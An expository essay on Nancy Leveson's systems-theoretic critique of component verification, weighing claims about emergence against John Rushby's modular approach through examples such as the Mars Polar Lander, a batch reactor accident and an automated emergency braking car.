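# The systems-theoretic critique of component verification in safety engineering

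## Components, hazards and control loops

Safety engineers try to keep machines, and the organizations that run them, from causing deaths, injuries and other serious losses. Much of their daily work is *component verification*, which means showing, by proof or by test, that one part of a machine meets its specification. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and the safety engineers who follow her argue that this work cannot by itself show that the whole machine is safe. Most of their evidence comes from aircraft, spacecraft and chemical plants, but Leveson's simplest example is a parked car.

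*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company in coastal Washington state, where car ferries link the islands and the mainland. The company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the cars were parked on a ferry, the ship's motion triggered the device. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferries stood idle until enough tow trucks arrived. No car component had failed, and the device worked as its designers intended. They designed it to detect movement with the engine off, which is probably a sign of theft on a street but happens to every parked car on a moving ferry.

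The handbook gives no names or dates for its story, but GeekWire covered a similar, smaller case in 2017. Three cars from BMW's car-sharing service ReachNow got stuck on Washington ferries over a holiday weekend, and two needed a tow. The company advised customers who had to take a ferry to carry their key card and leave a door unlocked. Three years later, a car from a different firm, GIG, stranded its driver on a ferry and kept 15 or 20 other vehicles from boarding. The ferry operator had asked people to stay in their vehicles because of the pandemic, so the driver had turned off the ignition and stayed inside without locking the doors. GeekWire found that GIG's anti-theft mode came on when a car sat unlocked with the ignition off, so following ReachNow's advice to leave a door unlocked would have triggered it.

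### Terms

A *system* is a set of components that act together toward some goal. The analyst chooses where it begins and ends, so a carmaker can treat an engine as a component while the engine's manufacturer treats it as a system. A component's *environment* is everything it interacts with, including the other components, the people nearby and the physical world.

A *specification* states how a component must behave and under what conditions. Verification checks the component against its specification, but doesn't check whether the specification is a good one. In a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM, Leveson argues that this limits every method of verification. Tests can show that software agrees with its requirements, and a formal proof can show that two formal models agree, but neither can show that the requirements are safe. Leveson adds that she has studied hundreds of software-related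 accidents over 40 years, and none came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. This is one expert's recollection, not a published count. The claim also depends heavily on the word "complete", since after an accident an investigator can usually think of a requirement that would have prevented it.

A *failure* occurs when a component does not perform its intended function, as defined in its specification. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance.

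A *loss* is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. Losses include death and injury, but also a wrecked spacecraft or a disrupted ferry timetable. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss in some worst-case surroundings. If a chemical plant releases toxic gas, the release is a hazard even if the wind carries the gas out over an empty sea and no loss occurs. The plant's designers cannot control the wind, so Leveson tells them to focus on the release. The definition also leaves out states that the system needs in order to do its job. Every midair collision requires two aircraft in the air, but an air traffic system cannot treat flying as a hazard. It can treat two aircraft flying closer together than the minimum separation as one. A *safety constraint* is a hazard restated as a requirement, in this case that aircraft must keep the minimum separation.

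Hazards depend on the system around a component, so an engineer cannot identify them all by examining the component alone. Leveson illustrates this with an automatic door. The door must not close on anyone, wherever it is installed. In a building, it should also open on request, because there may be a fire. On a train, opening on request is dangerous because the train may be moving or may have stopped short of the platform. Yet passengers must still be able to get out between stations in an emergency, so two of the train door's constraints conflict.

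### Reliability and safety

*Reliability* is the probability that something meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. *Safety*, in Leveson's usage, is the absence of losses. In simple machines, increasing reliability often increases safety.

A component can be reliable and still be unsafe. In the column, Leveson imagines someone firing a gun in an empty desert and then in a crowded shopping mall, where the gun is just as reliable but far more dangerous. The old railway semaphore shows that a component can also be unreliable but safe. A cable held its signal arm up against a weight, and if the cable broke, the weight dropped the arm to the stop position. A semaphore whose cable broke every week would have been very unreliable, but each failure would have safely stopped the trains.

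Reliability and safety can also conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does, the pressure is higher and the damage is worse. In *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, Leveson draws unreliable and unsafe scenarios as two overlapping circles, with a great many real accidents in the overlap. In her latest restatement, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she grants that many losses still come from broken components. Her complaint is about unsafe scenarios outside the overlap, which she believes are growing in number as computers take over control. Software does not wear out, and it keeps doing what its developers intended even where that is dangerous.

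### A car that brakes for itself

Much of the argument concerns control loops. A *controller* compares the state of a process with a goal and sends a command to an *actuator*, which acts on the process. A *sensor* reports the new state back to the controller. With a thermostat, the process is the temperature of a room and the actuator is the boiler. The loop is *closed* because the system's outputs influence its later inputs. The controller also needs a *process model*, a representation of the state the process is in. In a person this is a belief, and in a computer it may be a few stored variables. According to Leveson, the most common reason a controller does something unsafe is that this model is wrong, as when a driver does not see a pedestrian and so does not brake. Her accident model, STAMP, extends this loop to managers and regulators.

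The example that will run through the following sections is a car with automated emergency braking. It has four parts:

- The *perception module* is a neural network that takes images from a front camera and estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle. It is a *learned module*: its behavior comes from fitting it to example data, and no programmer wrote that behavior out.
- The *planner* uses the estimated distance and the car's speed to decide whether to brake and how hard.
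- The *brake controller* turns the planner's request into force at the wheels.
- The *driver* can brake, steer or accelerate at any moment, and forms expectations about what the automation will do.

The main hazard is that the car comes too close to an obstacle to avoid it. Another is that it brakes hard on a clear road, which leads to a loss if a truck is following closely. So neither braking nor failing to brake is always safe, and the system has no equivalent of the weight that returns a semaphore to its safe position.

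A stripped-down version of this car already serves researchers as a test problem. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, study a loop of camera, perception network and trained braking controller that runs 20 times a second, with a stationary obstacle and no driver. The same three researchers write out the physics in *Closing the Loop* (2026). If *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed, *a* the deceleration and δ the time step of 0.05 seconds, then each step gives

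*d*⁺ = *d* − *v*δ  and  *v*⁺ = *v* − *a*δ,

and the car must stop before *d* reaches zero.

Whether an error in the perception module is small enough to be safe depends on the planner and the brakes, so it cannot be determined by examining the module alone. At 20 meters per second (72 km/h), the car travels one meter between one decision and the next. With a steady deceleration of 8 meters per second squared, it needs *v*²/2*a*, or 25 meters, to stop. Suppose the planner starts to brake when the estimated distance is exactly 25 meters, but the perception module overestimates the distance by three meters. Braking then begins at 22 meters, and the car hits the obstacle at about 25 km/h. A planner that left a five-meter margin would have stopped the car in time despite the same error.

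Systems of this general kind exist outside proofs. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a simulated driving system in which a learned planner chooses a path and a separate emergency module can only slow the car along it. The module uses an existing object detector trained on a general collection of photographs. It keeps seven classes of traffic object and estimates their positions by assuming the road is flat. These choices are sensible, but each relies on an assumption about what the car will encounter.

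A US standard published in the Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), requires all new light vehicles to have automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians, and a collision warning. The warning requirement makes the driver part of the system by law. The deadline is September 2029, but Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that litigation and a regulatory freeze have left the standard's timing and final form uncertain.

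### Why engineers verify parts separately

Although context matters, there are good reasons to verify a component on its own. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International who has worked extensively on modular verification, lists economy, efficiency and quality. A maker can reuse a good component, and ought to be able to reuse the evidence gathered about it too. In *Composition of Critical Properties*, Rushby also describes the integration problems that can follow. Carmakers traditionally developed the engine and the transmission separately, each with its own control system, and could then need six months to make the two work together. Engineers understood the intended interactions, such as the transmission signalling the engine to retard its ignition during a gear change. The delays came from consequences nobody had anticipated and from details such as the timing of messages on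 the shared data line.

Suppliers are another reason. In a modern airliner, functions from different manufacturers share computers and data, and each manufacturer updates its own. The functions are integrated using an interface document that lists the signals and their formats. Leveson and Thomas retell an example from two authors at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, about a signal that means "flaps extended." It could report the position of the pilot's lever or that of the flaps, which may take five to ten seconds to follow, or may never follow if the hydraulics have failed. The flap supplier can switch from one meaning to the other without changing the interface document. Every function that reads the signal then receives a signal with a different meaning, and the people who could judge whether that matters work for other companies.

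The last reason is that proof tools cannot yet handle much more than a single component. Leveson cites an estimate that one aircraft collision-avoidance system has 10⁴⁰ possible states, far too many to test. Proof avoids checking states one by one, but it still takes a lot of computing. For the braking problem, Akinwande and colleagues divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With greyscale images, they proved the car safe in 6,536 cells and found an unsafe run in each of the others. This took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor. With color images, 1,825 cells were still undecided after 550 hours, most of them because the procedure had not reached them. Verification was also slower with a more accurate network. In roughly ten hours, the researchers could verify 120 cells with a small network whose distance estimates were off by 38 centimeters on average, but only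 10 cells with a larger network of a different design that was off by 17. All these results are for camera images generated by a program, and no formal guarantee connects that program to a real camera. The problem also has only two state variables and one stationary obstacle, and nobody is close to doing the same for a whole car in traffic with a person at the wheel.

According to Rushby's 2009 account, the FAA certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers. It approves any other component only as part of one of these, because its examiners need to see the component among the things it interacts with. Rushby observes that a single component can easily make an airplane unsafe, but none can make it safe by itself. Safety is in this sense *emergent*, a property of the whole. Rushby still favors modular reasoning, because examining everything in context was becoming "ruinously expensive, even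 infeasible." He aims to develop a method that builds the case for the whole out of cases for the parts.

Leveson and Rushby thus agree on *the weaker claim*, that verifying individual components is not enough to establish system safety. *The stronger claim* is that no method that reasons from component guarantees to the whole can establish it, and Rushby's program depends on this claim being false. If someone proves that every part of the braking car meets its specification, what have they learned about the car's safety? Where the proofs fall short, can better reasoning from the parts to the whole fill the gap, or must the knowledge come from somewhere else?

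## What it means to call safety emergent

Leveson and Rushby both call safety emergent but draw different conclusions from it, partly because the word is ambiguous. The stronger claim would follow almost directly from one meaning of "emergent," but in another sense, calling safety emergent means little more than that the designers were surprised.

### From weight to strong emergence

The weight of a car is the sum of the weights of its parts, however a mechanic bolts them together. Philosophers call such a property *resultant*. *Composition, Cooperation, and Coordination of Computational Systems* (2016) puts the idea in mathematical form. If comp is the operation that assembles parts *S*₁ to *S*ₙ into a whole, a property α is *compositional* when some function comp_α satisfies

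α(comp(*S*₁, …, *S*ₙ)) = comp_α(α(*S*₁), …, α(*S*ₙ)).

In words, anyone who knows α for each part can work out α for the whole. For mass, the function is addition. The paper calls every property without such a function emergent, which is a broad definition. A circuit containing a resistor, a coil and a capacitor has a resonance frequency, but none of the three has one alone. The frequency is therefore emergent by this definition, even though it can be calculated from other properties of the parts, the coil's inductance *L* and the capacitor's capacitance *C*, as 1/(2π√(*LC*)).

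Weight also depends on context, so dependence on context doesn't separate safety from weight either. Gavan Lintern, a writer on human factors, points out that weight is a relation between mass and gravity. A car would weigh nothing without gravity, even though its parts would be the same.

Rushby's 2012 talk *On Emergent Misbehavior* describes two more demanding senses of emergence. A system shows *weak emergence* if one can compute the behavior of the whole from the parts, but only by simulation, because no accurate description of the system is simpler than the system itself. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead, comes close. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbors. The rules fit in two lines, but in general the only way to learn what a large starting pattern will do is to run it.

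With *strong emergence*, it is not obvious that one can compute the behavior of the whole from its parts at all. The usual reason is *downward causation*, in which the whole influences its parts. When a flock flies around an obstacle, each bird responds to its neighbors, so the flock constrains the individual birds.

Engineers use the same words differently. SEBoK's *Emergence*, an entry in a reference guide for systems engineers, describes a usage in which "weak" emergence is the kind designers expect and "strong" emergence is the kind they don't, such as the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada. *Safely managing the emergent properties of complex systems*, from the IET, a British engineering institution, says in one sentence both that emergent properties belong to no single element and that the designers may not have expected them. But a property can belong to no single element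 and still be expected. No single part of an airplane can fly, for example, but its designers expect the whole airplane to.

Leveson calls safety emergent in the sense that it "arises when components interact within a larger context," as quoted in the trade magazine *Control*. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey, takes her to mean that safety depends on elements of the environment as well as of the system. One of her examples is a machine whose power must never be on while its access door is open. An inspector who looks only at the power supply, or only at the door, cannot tell whether the machine meets this requirement.

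*Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016), a blog post on Leveson's book, attributes to her a "strong conception" of emergence, the view that a system's properties do not reduce to those of its components. Some of her wording is consistent with this reading, but her practice fits it badly. Her hazard analysis traces hazards to particular commands and feedback signals, which would be impossible if nobody could work out how the parts and their connections produce the behavior of the whole.

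### A goal with a missing term

Black and Koopman (2009), in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, tried to make the engineering sense exact. As Rushby summarizes their approach, it starts from a safety goal *G* for the whole system and looks for a local goal for each component. The goal is *composable* if it holds exactly when all the local goals hold:

*G* ⇔ *G*₁ ∧ *G*₂ ∧ … ∧ *G*ₙ.

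It is *emergent* if the equivalence needs a further, unknown term:

*G* ⇔ *G*₁ ∧ *G*₂ ∧ … ∧ *G*ₙ ∧ *X*.

*X* stands for whatever the local goals leave out, and the engineer tries to make it as small as possible.

Leveson's access door example shows how a term can be missing when a system's safety goal *G* is divided into local goals. The power is on or off and the door is open or closed, which gives four combinations, and the rule forbids only having the power on while the door is open. No pair of separate rules, one for the power and one for the door, permits exactly the other three. Welding the door shut would be safe but would also forbid the harmless state in which the door is open and the power is off. Safety requires only that the local goals imply *G*, not that they be equivalent to it, and designers often give up equivalence for a simple rule.

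In the braking car, suppose the perception module never overestimates the distance by more than three meters, the planner commands full braking once the estimate falls to 30 meters, and the brakes deliver 8 meters per second squared. When the estimate reaches 30 meters, the obstacle is at least 27 meters away. At 20 meters per second, the car may cover one more meter before the planner's next decision, which leaves 26 meters, and it needs about 25 to stop. Meeting the three local goals is therefore enough to prevent a collision, provided that the car is going no faster than 20 meters per second, the obstacle isn't moving toward it and the driver isn't pressing the accelerator. These conditions belong to *X* until someone writes them down.

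Black and Koopman find local goals with a method called Indirect Control Path Analysis. It identifies the components that affect a goal, directly or through other components, and divides the goal among them. They had already tried it on an elevator with distributed controls and on a semi-autonomous car. For the 2009 paper, they derived goals for the key subsystems of a semi-autonomous vehicle and monitored both the system goals and the subsystem goals while an implementation of the vehicle ran. The subsystem monitors detected some violations of the system goals and missed others. Monitoring both levels also exposed safety-related errors that human testers might not have noticed.

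In each miss, a system goal failed while the monitored subgoals held. A single miss proves that the subgoals did not imply the system goal, so *X* was not empty, but it doesn't prove that *X* was unavoidable. The monitors would have missed the same violation whether no set of subgoals could have covered the goal or the engineers had forgotten a subgoal. *Emergence in Multi-agent Systems* (2025) offers a more recent definition with the same ambiguity. It identifies emergent effects with mismatches between the true specification of the whole and its local approximation, but a mismatch may only mean that the approximation was poor.

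Rushby objects that Black and Koopman's scheme rests on an "impoverished view" of how local goals combine when components interact. He doesn't elaborate, but the access door suggests what is wrong. If the door sensor's goal is to report any opening, and the power controller's goal is to cut the power when it receives that report, the two goals secure the safety rule except during the short delay between the opening and the cut. A lock that keeps the door shut until the power is off removes that delay. The engineer shrank the missing term by letting one component's goal refer to signals from another.

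### Emergent or just unexpected?

Rushby also suspects more generally that "emergence," as people apply it to system failures, is "more glitter than substance." Before quantum mechanics, chemists had good theories of how substances combine, but nobody could derive those theories from physics. The British Emergentists, a school of philosophers, took chemistry as a leading case of emergence, and their school declined after quantum mechanics supplied much of the missing explanation. Rushby infers from this history that emergence is relative to our models. A quality counts as emergent until someone explains it, and then it becomes resultant. When a complex system fails in a way its designers did not predict, he thinks the failure is probably just unexpected rather than emergent, though he allows that it may be useful to treat such failures as a distinct kind.

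Vinerbi, Bondavalli and Lollini (2010), in *Emergence*, take a similar view and attribute emergence to lack of knowledge. According to Rushby, they propose that engineers rate their ignorance of each part as low, medium or high, work out how it accumulates, and consider replacing the parts they understand least.

Hermann Kopetz, a computer engineer in Vienna, helped Rushby with the talk but later defended a different view. In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues write about networks of independent systems that each combine computers with physical processes. They want a definition of emergence that does not depend on the observer. They propose that a phenomenon of the whole is emergent if and only if it is "of a new kind" compared with what the parts show in isolation. It is of a new kind if explaining it takes concepts that do not apply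 to the isolated parts. The definition applies whether or not anyone can explain the phenomenon or predicted it.

Their clearest example is deadlock. In a seat reservation system, one type of process locks the payment and then the seat, while another locks the seat and then the payment. Any number of processes of one type can run together without deadlock. If the system mixes the types, one process may hold the payment while another holds the seat, and each then waits forever for the other, even though every process is correct on its own. Deadlock baffled programmers when it first appeared, but computer scientists had fully explained it by about 1970, and students now learn how to deal with it. On Rushby's account, deadlock stopped being emergent around 1970. Kopetz and colleagues still consider it emergent, but now as an expected danger that designers can guard against.

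This second way of talking helps because emergent properties in Kopetz's sense can be useful and provable. Computers on a network can keep a common time by exchanging clock readings, calculating a shared value and correcting their own clocks to match. To tolerate *k* faulty clocks, the network needs at least 3*k* + 1 clocks, so four clocks can survive the failure of one. No single clock can survive its own failure, so the tolerance belongs to the group, yet it follows from assumptions about the individual clocks and how they communicate.

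The definition is less independent of the observer than intended. The paper says that the notion of halting forever does not exist in the world of a single process, but a single program caught in an endless loop never finishes either. Whether deadlock is of a new kind depends on how one describes the process beforehand, so some of Rushby's relativity remains.

### Traffic jams and collisions

Rushby's own test case is the traffic jam. A model in which each car travels at its preferred speed has no jams. Jams appear when the model adds a rule that in heavy traffic a faster car cannot overtake a slower one and has to brake. More sophisticated models also predict *phantom* jams, which are waves of slow traffic not caused by an accident or roadworks. The braking rule puts downward causation into the description of the individual car, so what looked like strong emergence becomes an ordinary consequence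 of the model.

That supports Rushby, but the new rule describes how a car behaves behind another car. An engineer would not find it by testing one car on an empty road, however thoroughly. The word "jam" also still applies to traffic, not to individual cars. Rushby himself says that some computer network failures are expressed in the language of the whole system, "like phantom traffic jams." To rule out such jams, engineers have to set a condition on a whole line of cars, called string stability.

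"Collision" is a harder case for him. The brake controller has no variable for an obstacle, so nobody can write "no collision" in its terms. Doing so requires a statement connecting the two levels, which Kopetz and colleagues call a *bridge law*. A finer model of the brakes, with pad temperatures and hydraulic pressures, would not help. For the braking car, the bridge law is the equations of motion, which turn deceleration into speed and distance. "No collision" then becomes the requirement that the car stop before *d* reaches zero, which a computer can check, as Akinwande and colleagues did for their simulated car.

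But the requirement covers only one of the car's two main hazards. A car that braked hard at every shadow would satisfy it, but a truck would eventually hit it from behind. However accurate the models of the camera, planner and brakes are, someone still has to think of the truck, add it to the model and decide that being hit by it counts as a loss. Rushby accepts something close to this when he says that a verified system can still fail because nobody thought of a property that mattered, perhaps one that can be expressed only in terms of the whole system.

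Monitoring the whole system while it runs has the same problem. Kopetz and colleagues recommend an independent monitor that compares the system's actual state with the intended one and intervenes when they diverge. They argue that such a monitor, acting within a fraction of a millisecond, could have prevented the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. This is conjecture, since they also report that investigators had not yet established the cause of the crash. Even if they are right, someone would have had to specify beforehand which market states were abnormal enough to justify halting trade.

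### The sense the critique needs

The weaker claim requires only that safety is a property of the whole, and that examining the parts one at a time is not enough to define it or to determine whether it holds. The term "collision" shows how the first difficulty can arise, and the access door shows how the second can. Neither example is mysterious or depends on surprise. Even if a designer foresees every interaction, inspecting the door alone does not show that the machine is safe.

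Leveson's followers would need a further argument to get from "safety is emergent" to the stronger claim that no method can derive safety from component guarantees. Strong emergence might support that claim, if no one could derive the behavior of the whole by reasoning from the parts. But Kopetz and colleagues, who insist that emergence is real, hold that the behavior of the engineered systems they study is explainable in principle. The resonant circuit and the synchronized clocks also show that a property can be absent from every part and still follow from what engineers know about the parts and their connections.

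Weak emergence might supply a practical version of that argument. If simulating the whole system were the only way to find out what it does, reasoning from the parts would save no work, and Rushby's program would be much less useful even if it were sound in principle. Whether a given system has to be simulated as a whole depends on how its parts interact, and calling its safety emergent does not show that it does.

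## Accidents in which no component fails: the STAMP argument

Leveson's case against relying on component verification rests more on particular accidents than on the word "emergent". One is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which had to slow its descent with engines before touching down on its legs. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief spurious signals. Leveson writes that this noise was normal and expected, so the legs had not failed. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the spacecraft had landed, and they wrote their program accordingly. The program shut the engines off too early, and the lander crashed.

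Leveson calls this a *component interaction accident* because it results from how the parts interacted. In a *component failure accident*, one or more parts fail, and one failure may set off others. She developed her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), to cover both.

### Constraints, control structures and process models

Most older accident models describe an accident as a chain of events. For example, an object appears in front of a car, the driver brakes, the car skids into a tree, and the impact throws the driver out. Leveson (2004) objects in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* that such chains have no natural place for feedback and that the choice of events is largely subjective. Investigators tend to pick broken parts and human errors. She had earlier tried to repair the approach by adding two levels, one for the conditions behind the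 events and one for the systemic causes behind the conditions. She applied this version to eight aerospace accidents and found it an improvement, but it gave little help in deciding which events and conditions to include.

STAMP starts from safety constraints instead of events. For the lander, the constraint is that the descent engines must stay on until the spacecraft reaches the surface. An accident occurs when the system does not enforce such a constraint. This definition also covers accidents in which a part breaks. If a valve sticks, the analyst asks why it stuck, why that led to an accident, and what constraint on the whole system would have made a stuck valve harmless.

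The *control structure* is the hierarchy of people, organizations and machines that should enforce the constraints. Each level restricts the level below and needs feedback from it. For the braking car, a regulator sets rules for the carmaker, the carmaker's managers set standards for its engineers, and the engineers design a planner that commands the brakes. Test results, incident reports and sensor readings go back up the hierarchy. Leveson draws one such hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it, with links between them, because the designers' assumptions may stop being true in use. For example, the designers of implanted pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults lying quietly in a doctor's office while the device was programmed, but doctors later began to implant pacemakers in children.

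A control structure can also decay without anyone intending it to. Union Carbide and the Indian government blamed the release of toxic gas at Bhopal on a worker who had cleaned a pipe improperly. In Leveson's account, the worker played a minor part, and a series of earlier decisions had brought the plant to a point where almost any slip could cause a disaster.

The remaining concept is the controller's process model. Leveson cites a theorem by Conant and Ashby (1970) that an effective controller must contain a model of the process it controls. The lander's software had a model in which the spacecraft was on the ground, and turning off the engines was correct under that model.

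### A batch reactor and a gearbox alarm

An accident at a British chemical plant shows the same pattern in more detail. Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist at the chemical company ICI, described it in an October 1981 newsletter, *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations* (Kletz, 1981). The plant belonged to another company and made its product in batches. A catalyst started a reaction that gave off heat. Vapor from the reactor rose into a reflux condenser, where cooling water turned it back into liquid. A computer controlled the process, and the accident unfolded as follows:

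1. The computer's programmers had given it a single rule for all faults: leave every controlled variable as it is and sound an alarm.
2. Catalyst entered the reactor, and the computer began to increase the flow of cooling water.
3. Just then, the computer received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low.
4. It followed the rule, sounding the alarm and holding the water at its low initial flow.
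5. The operators went to find out why the oil was low and discovered that the level was normal.
6. By then the reactor had overheated. A relief valve opened and discharged the contents into the air.

Leaving the controls alone is sensible when a plant is running steadily, since the current settings are known to work, but dangerous when the plant is in the middle of a change. The rule applied even when a reaction had just begun, and the alarm drew the operators' attention to the oil. At a higher level of the control structure, the company had carried out a hazard study, but the people who did it treated the computer as a "black box" and did not understand what it would do. Kletz called this a fault of analysis, not of the hardware or the program.

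Leveson's lecture notes *Software System Safety* (2004) present the reactor under the heading "Accident with No Component Failures," and her 2011 book repeats the claim. Kletz's account makes it doubtful. The oil level was normal, so the signal was false, and something in the sensing equipment had presumably failed. The lander is a clearer example of an accident without component failure, because the noise in that case was expected.

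If the oil really had been low, the computer would have held the water at the same low flow and the reactor would still have overheated, so the false signal was not the main problem. A perfect oil sensor would have prevented this accident, but a genuine fault at a bad moment could still have caused another.

### The argument

Leveson's reasoning is spread over many texts, but it can be set out in four premises:

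1. Losses occur even when every component meets its specification.
2. Whether a component's action is safe depends on the system around it.
3. A component's specification can itself be the flaw.
4. Analyzing parts separately presupposes that their interactions are known and limited.

### Is a bad specification a failure?

Leveson's most detailed recent example of a loss in which every component met its specification is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant after a stop to replace the catalyst. While they were warming the reactors with liquid ethylbenzene, it reacted unexpectedly with the new catalyst and produced gas. An automatic system then closed the outlet to the flare, the stack where the plant burns off waste gas. The system was designed to do this to keep liquid out of the flare, but closing the outlet also trapped the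 gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded. Leveson stresses that the safety equipment worked as designed until the vessels burst.

That is true of the equipment but not of the whole plant. By Leveson's own account, the operators did not respond to alarms, and management had assigned people to the startup who lacked the qualifications that the site's safety report required. She counts people and organizations as components, so not every component at Moerdijk met its specification.

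A critic can go further and count a wrong specification as a failure. Somebody gave the lander's software engineers the wrong information, and somebody wrote the reactor's single rule for all faults. On this view, the designers failed even if the hardware and software did not. STAMP makes the objection harder to avoid because its control structure includes designers, managers and hazard analysts. The more of them the analyst includes, the harder it is to find an accident in which nobody failed to do their job.

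Leveson's first reply is that, by her definition, a part that meets its specification has not failed, however bad the result. This alone settles only how to use the word "failed", and her better reply concerns remedies. Engineers often protect against failure by installing spare components, which is called *redundancy*. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that this works only if components fail at random. A second computer at the reactor, programmed with the same rule, would also have held the water flow down. Checking the program against its specification would not have helped either, because the program would have passed.

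This reply is enough for Leveson's purpose. She needs only an accident, such as the lander's, in which the parts that engineers would have verified met their specifications, even if some person or organization did something wrong.

### Checking the whole system

The reactor also shows that safety depends on context. Holding the water valve in position was harmless in steady operation but dangerous just after the catalyst went in.

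Most verification engineers would agree that context matters, and many also check properties of whole systems, as Akinwande and colleagues did for the simulated braking car. If component verification is only one stage of the work, it is a weak criticism to say that it can't establish safety by itself.

Leveson does not reject such checks. In the 2004 report, she and her colleagues model both the human and the technical parts of TCAS II, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, in a formal language that a computer can execute. Her objections are mainly about size and timing. In the 2026 paper, she argues that systems with millions of lines of software are too complex to assure after they have been built. By then, changing the requirements is so expensive that everyone is under pressure not to find a serious problem. She cites the official report on a British Nimrod military aircraft that crashed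 in Afghanistan in 2006, which found that the people assuring its safety had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for ways it might not be.

This is a strong criticism of how organizations use safety evidence, but it applies to other evidence as well as proof. Managers who want a particular answer would put the same pressure on a late hazard analysis. The criticism also doesn't rule out checking a design against system properties early, when changes are still cheap.

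### Correcting the specification

Leveson's lecture notes list three ways in which software can be "correct" and still unsafe. The requirements may specify unsafe behavior, as the reactor's rule did. They may omit something that safety requires. Or the software may do something unsafe that the requirements never mention. Most requirements describe only normal operation, so Leveson wants them to also cover abnormal conditions and state what the software must *not* do.

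She then corrects the reactor's specification with a system constraint that water must be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst is added. From this she derives the software constraint that the software must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. A programmer can implement that rule, and an engineer can verify it by ordinary means.

But the corrected constraint may not be good enough. In Kletz's account, the water was already flowing when the alarm came, but too slowly. The reactor overheated even though Leveson's system constraint, read literally, held throughout. The constraint has to require enough water to remove the heat the reaction will produce.

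Leaving every variable as it is when a fault occurs would be unsafe even if full cooling were established before any catalyst entered. If an alarm arrives while the catalyst valve is open, the computer leaves it open and catalyst keeps pouring in, perhaps until the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it. The software therefore needs a different response at each stage of the batch. Kletz recommended something similar in 1981, which was to consider every fault separately, for every operating mode, and ask exactly what the computer will do. He wanted to keep the existing kind of hazard study but have its users examine the computer's internal workings.

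So a better specification can make verification worth more. How much more depends on whether the people who write it know which interactions matter.

### When a system divides well

The fourth premise addresses this. Leveson argues that engineers could anticipate how the parts of older electromechanical systems would interact, and could test the designs thoroughly before use. Software removed many of the physical limits on the number of connections in a design. She identifies two properties that cause trouble. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or expected. *Tight coupling* means that a change in one part quickly affects others, leaving little time to intervene.

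The premise is about what engineers' reasoning needs, not what engineers believe. Leveson (2020) writes in *Safety III* that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who thought everything could be foreseen. But if someone proves facts about the planner and the brakes separately and then concludes that the car is safe, the conclusion is only as good as the account of how the two affect each other.

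A defender of modular methods can accept this argument but reply that it applies only to bad decomposition. Leveson herself, writing with Dulac and Marais, argues that air traffic control is as safe as it is because its designers deliberately divided it. They split the airspace into sectors and each flight into phases such as takeoff, cruise and arrival. Strict procedures govern how one controller hands an aircraft to the next, and ample spacing between aircraft gives controllers time to correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous. The design keeps interactions known and limited, which is also the aim of engineers who partition shared computers in aircraft.

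Dulac and colleagues say that simpler, less tightly coupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals as complex ones. Designers choose tight coupling because it often adds functions or improves efficiency. In air traffic control, for instance, spacing aircraft farther apart may reduce the number that can land. How much efficiency to give up for safety is partly a political and ethical question.

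Leveson's better reply is what she calls *asynchronous evolution*, where one part of a system changes and related parts do not. The Ariane 5 rocket followed a different trajectory from Ariane 4, but its inertial reference software had not changed to match. At Moerdijk, scientists had originally shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene. The catalyst's composition changed over the years, but nobody repeated the test, and both operators and designers still believed that a runaway reaction was impossible. A sound division of a system can thus become unsound without any change to the documents that describe it.

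The division can also run between organizations. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium while working away from its usual route. At high spring tides the ramp there could not reach the ship's upper vehicle deck, so the crew filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. The first officer normally stayed on deck until the doors were closed, but that day he left early to keep to the schedule, as had become common. Dulac and colleagues reproduce an analysis by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, in which the people who made decisions about the ship, the harbor, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable did not know how their choices affected one another, so each choice could look reasonable to the person making it.

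These cases show that a good decomposition can be hard to achieve and maintain, but not that it is impossible. Air traffic control is evidence that it can sometimes be done.

### Two conclusions of different strength

The four premises support the weaker claim, that verifying components one by one is not enough to establish system safety. Let *S*₁ to *S*ₙ be the specifications of the verified components and *G* the safety goal for the whole. In the lander accident, every relevant *S* was true and *G* was false. One such case is enough to show that

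*S*₁ ∧ *S*₂ ∧ … ∧ *S*ₙ does not in general imply *G*.

The implication can fail because safety depends on context, and flawed specifications are one common case. None of the objections refutes this. Calling a bad specification a failure does not make *G* true, and checking system properties as well means accepting that component checks are not enough.

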